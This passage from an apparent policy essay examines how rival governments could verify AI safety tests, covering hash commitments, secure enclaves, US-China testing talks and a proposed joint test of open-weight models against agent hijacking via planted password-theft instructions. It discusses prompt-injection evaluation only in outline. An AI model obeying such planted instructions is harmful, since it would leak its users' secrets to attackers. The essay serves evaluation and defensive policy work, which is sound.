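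The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they had read was the code running in Britain's networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce the same software from the same source code. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem, because the ministry can confirm that it runs the same file CAISI tested if the hashes match. A similar problem remains at the training stage, however, because nobody outside Z.ai can confirm which training data produced the weights.

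Britain knew about the defects when it decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks. It reversed this decision in July and ordered phone companies to remove the equipment by the end of 2027. It said it did so because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, making future products too hard to assess.

The centre therefore succeeded as a technical exercise, and it is good evidence that a suspicious government and a Chinese company can agree on how to carry out an inspection. But ten years of findings didn't settle whether Britain would use the equipment. The same could happen to a government that spends heavily on testing GLM and then faces American sanctions on Z.ai.

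### Testing without showing the questions

Private questions are the main thing a second government can't check in CAISI's work. CAISI could remove some of the doubt without revealing any of them. Before a test, an evaluator can publish

commitment = SHA-256(questions + random text)

and keep both the questions and the random text secret. The random text stops outsiders from guessing a question and checking whether it gives the same hash. When the evaluator later retires the questions, it publishes everything, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that nothing has changed. CAISI could do the same with its list of benchmarks. It says it fixed the list for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and a published hash would have let readers confirm this.

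A commitment shows that the questions are the original ones, but the reader still has to trust the score until the evaluator reveals the questions. A secure enclave could help. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read them. One party loads a model, the other loads the questions, and both approve the program that runs the test. The chip then signs a statement giving the hashes of what it ran, and only the agreed result leaves the enclave.

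NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools of this kind. OpenMined earlier ran a pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic to show that an evaluator and a developer could each keep their side secret, using a small, old model as a stand-in. Testing a frontier agent this way is much harder because the agent has to use tools and run for hours on many chips at once. NIST is also launching a "sequestered testbed", an environment where researchers can run evaluations. Sequestered testing generally means bringing the system to the hidden test data, so that the data never leaves the evaluator.

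For Chinese open-weight models, half of the problem is already solved because their weights are public. Indonesia's government could load its own copy of GLM-5.2 into an enclave, CAISI could load its hijacking scenarios, and both would see the score. Testing a closed model this way would require much more from its developer. Anthropic, for example, would have to agree to put its weights on a machine it doesn't fully control.

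Secure enclaves require trust in the chipmaker, which holds the keys behind the chip's signed statement, and most processors with suitable enclaves come from American companies. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China, so Beijing is unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof of an American result. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so these proofs are impractical for long tests of large models.

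An enclave also can't show whether the questions are reasonable. If CAISI's biology set includes questions any student should be able to ask, the refusal rate will be misleading even if it is verified. People whom both sides trust would have to read at least a sample of the questions. Gomes suggests an international institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors see sensitive sites and report on them to all members. That may be the right kind of body, but it would take years to set up and would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

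### Could American and Chinese testers work together?

The US and Chinese governments have recently started to talk about testing. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, they discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting is due by November, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

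The most relevant statement is from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This would be a start on an agreed protocol, though Bessent didn't promise shared results or joint testing. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the speech, mentions the dialogue and its aim of guarding against shared risks but leaves out the exchange on testing.

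A week after the speech, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). There seems to be no public report that the November AI talks took place. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Both positions leave room for a technical exchange between testers, which doesn't require a global rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

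Mistrust is the obvious obstacle, and each side has given the other reasons for it. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue US-China AI talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade Americans who oppose the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to tell their testers to reveal as little as possible.

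A more specific objection to cooperation between the testers is that developers might train on shared test questions. If CAISI gave its hijacking scenarios to a Chinese state laboratory, Chinese developers could use them to raise their models' scores without making the models safer against new attacks. American developers could do the same with Chinese questions. The testers can mostly avoid this by using the same attacker tasks, hiding places and scoring rules, while each side writes its own emails and keeps them private.

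The risk of spreading dangerous knowledge is harder to deal with. A record of which prompts got a model to help with a pathogen is partly a set of instructions, and a better method for measuring attack skill may also help attackers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weighed such risks across different kinds of research and concluded that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation. The concern seems right for biology and exploit development, where the two governments should probably exchange no more than an overall rating, if that. It is much weaker for agent hijacking, because defenders in both countries need to know about the same attacks and many of them are already public.

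Either government could also use the results politically, by quoting only the favourable ones or by presenting a joint test as proof that its companies' models are safe. Ten days after the speech about exchanging best practices, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides agreed before a test to publish all its results, selective quotation would at least be easy to expose. The Huawei centre is somewhat encouraging because its board kept publishing unflattering reports about the company that paid for the inspections.

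Legal restrictions could also limit cooperation on testing. China's proposed export controls on AI technologies might cover some testing tools, although the ministries responsible say the rules would allow normal international exchange and cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). American officials would have to decide whether CAISI's staff may work on a test with a laboratory that also serves the Chinese state.

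A realistic first exercise would avoid most of these problems. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test one American and one Chinese open-weight model, such as Ergo and GLM-5.3, for resistance to hijacking. They would publish the hashes and settings beforehand, use public attacks, and plant instructions to steal a password, which both governments already regard as a threat. Neither would need the other's secrets or a developer's permission. If their scores differed by more than chance allows, a laboratory in a third country, such as Singapore or Brazil, could download the same models and repeat the test.
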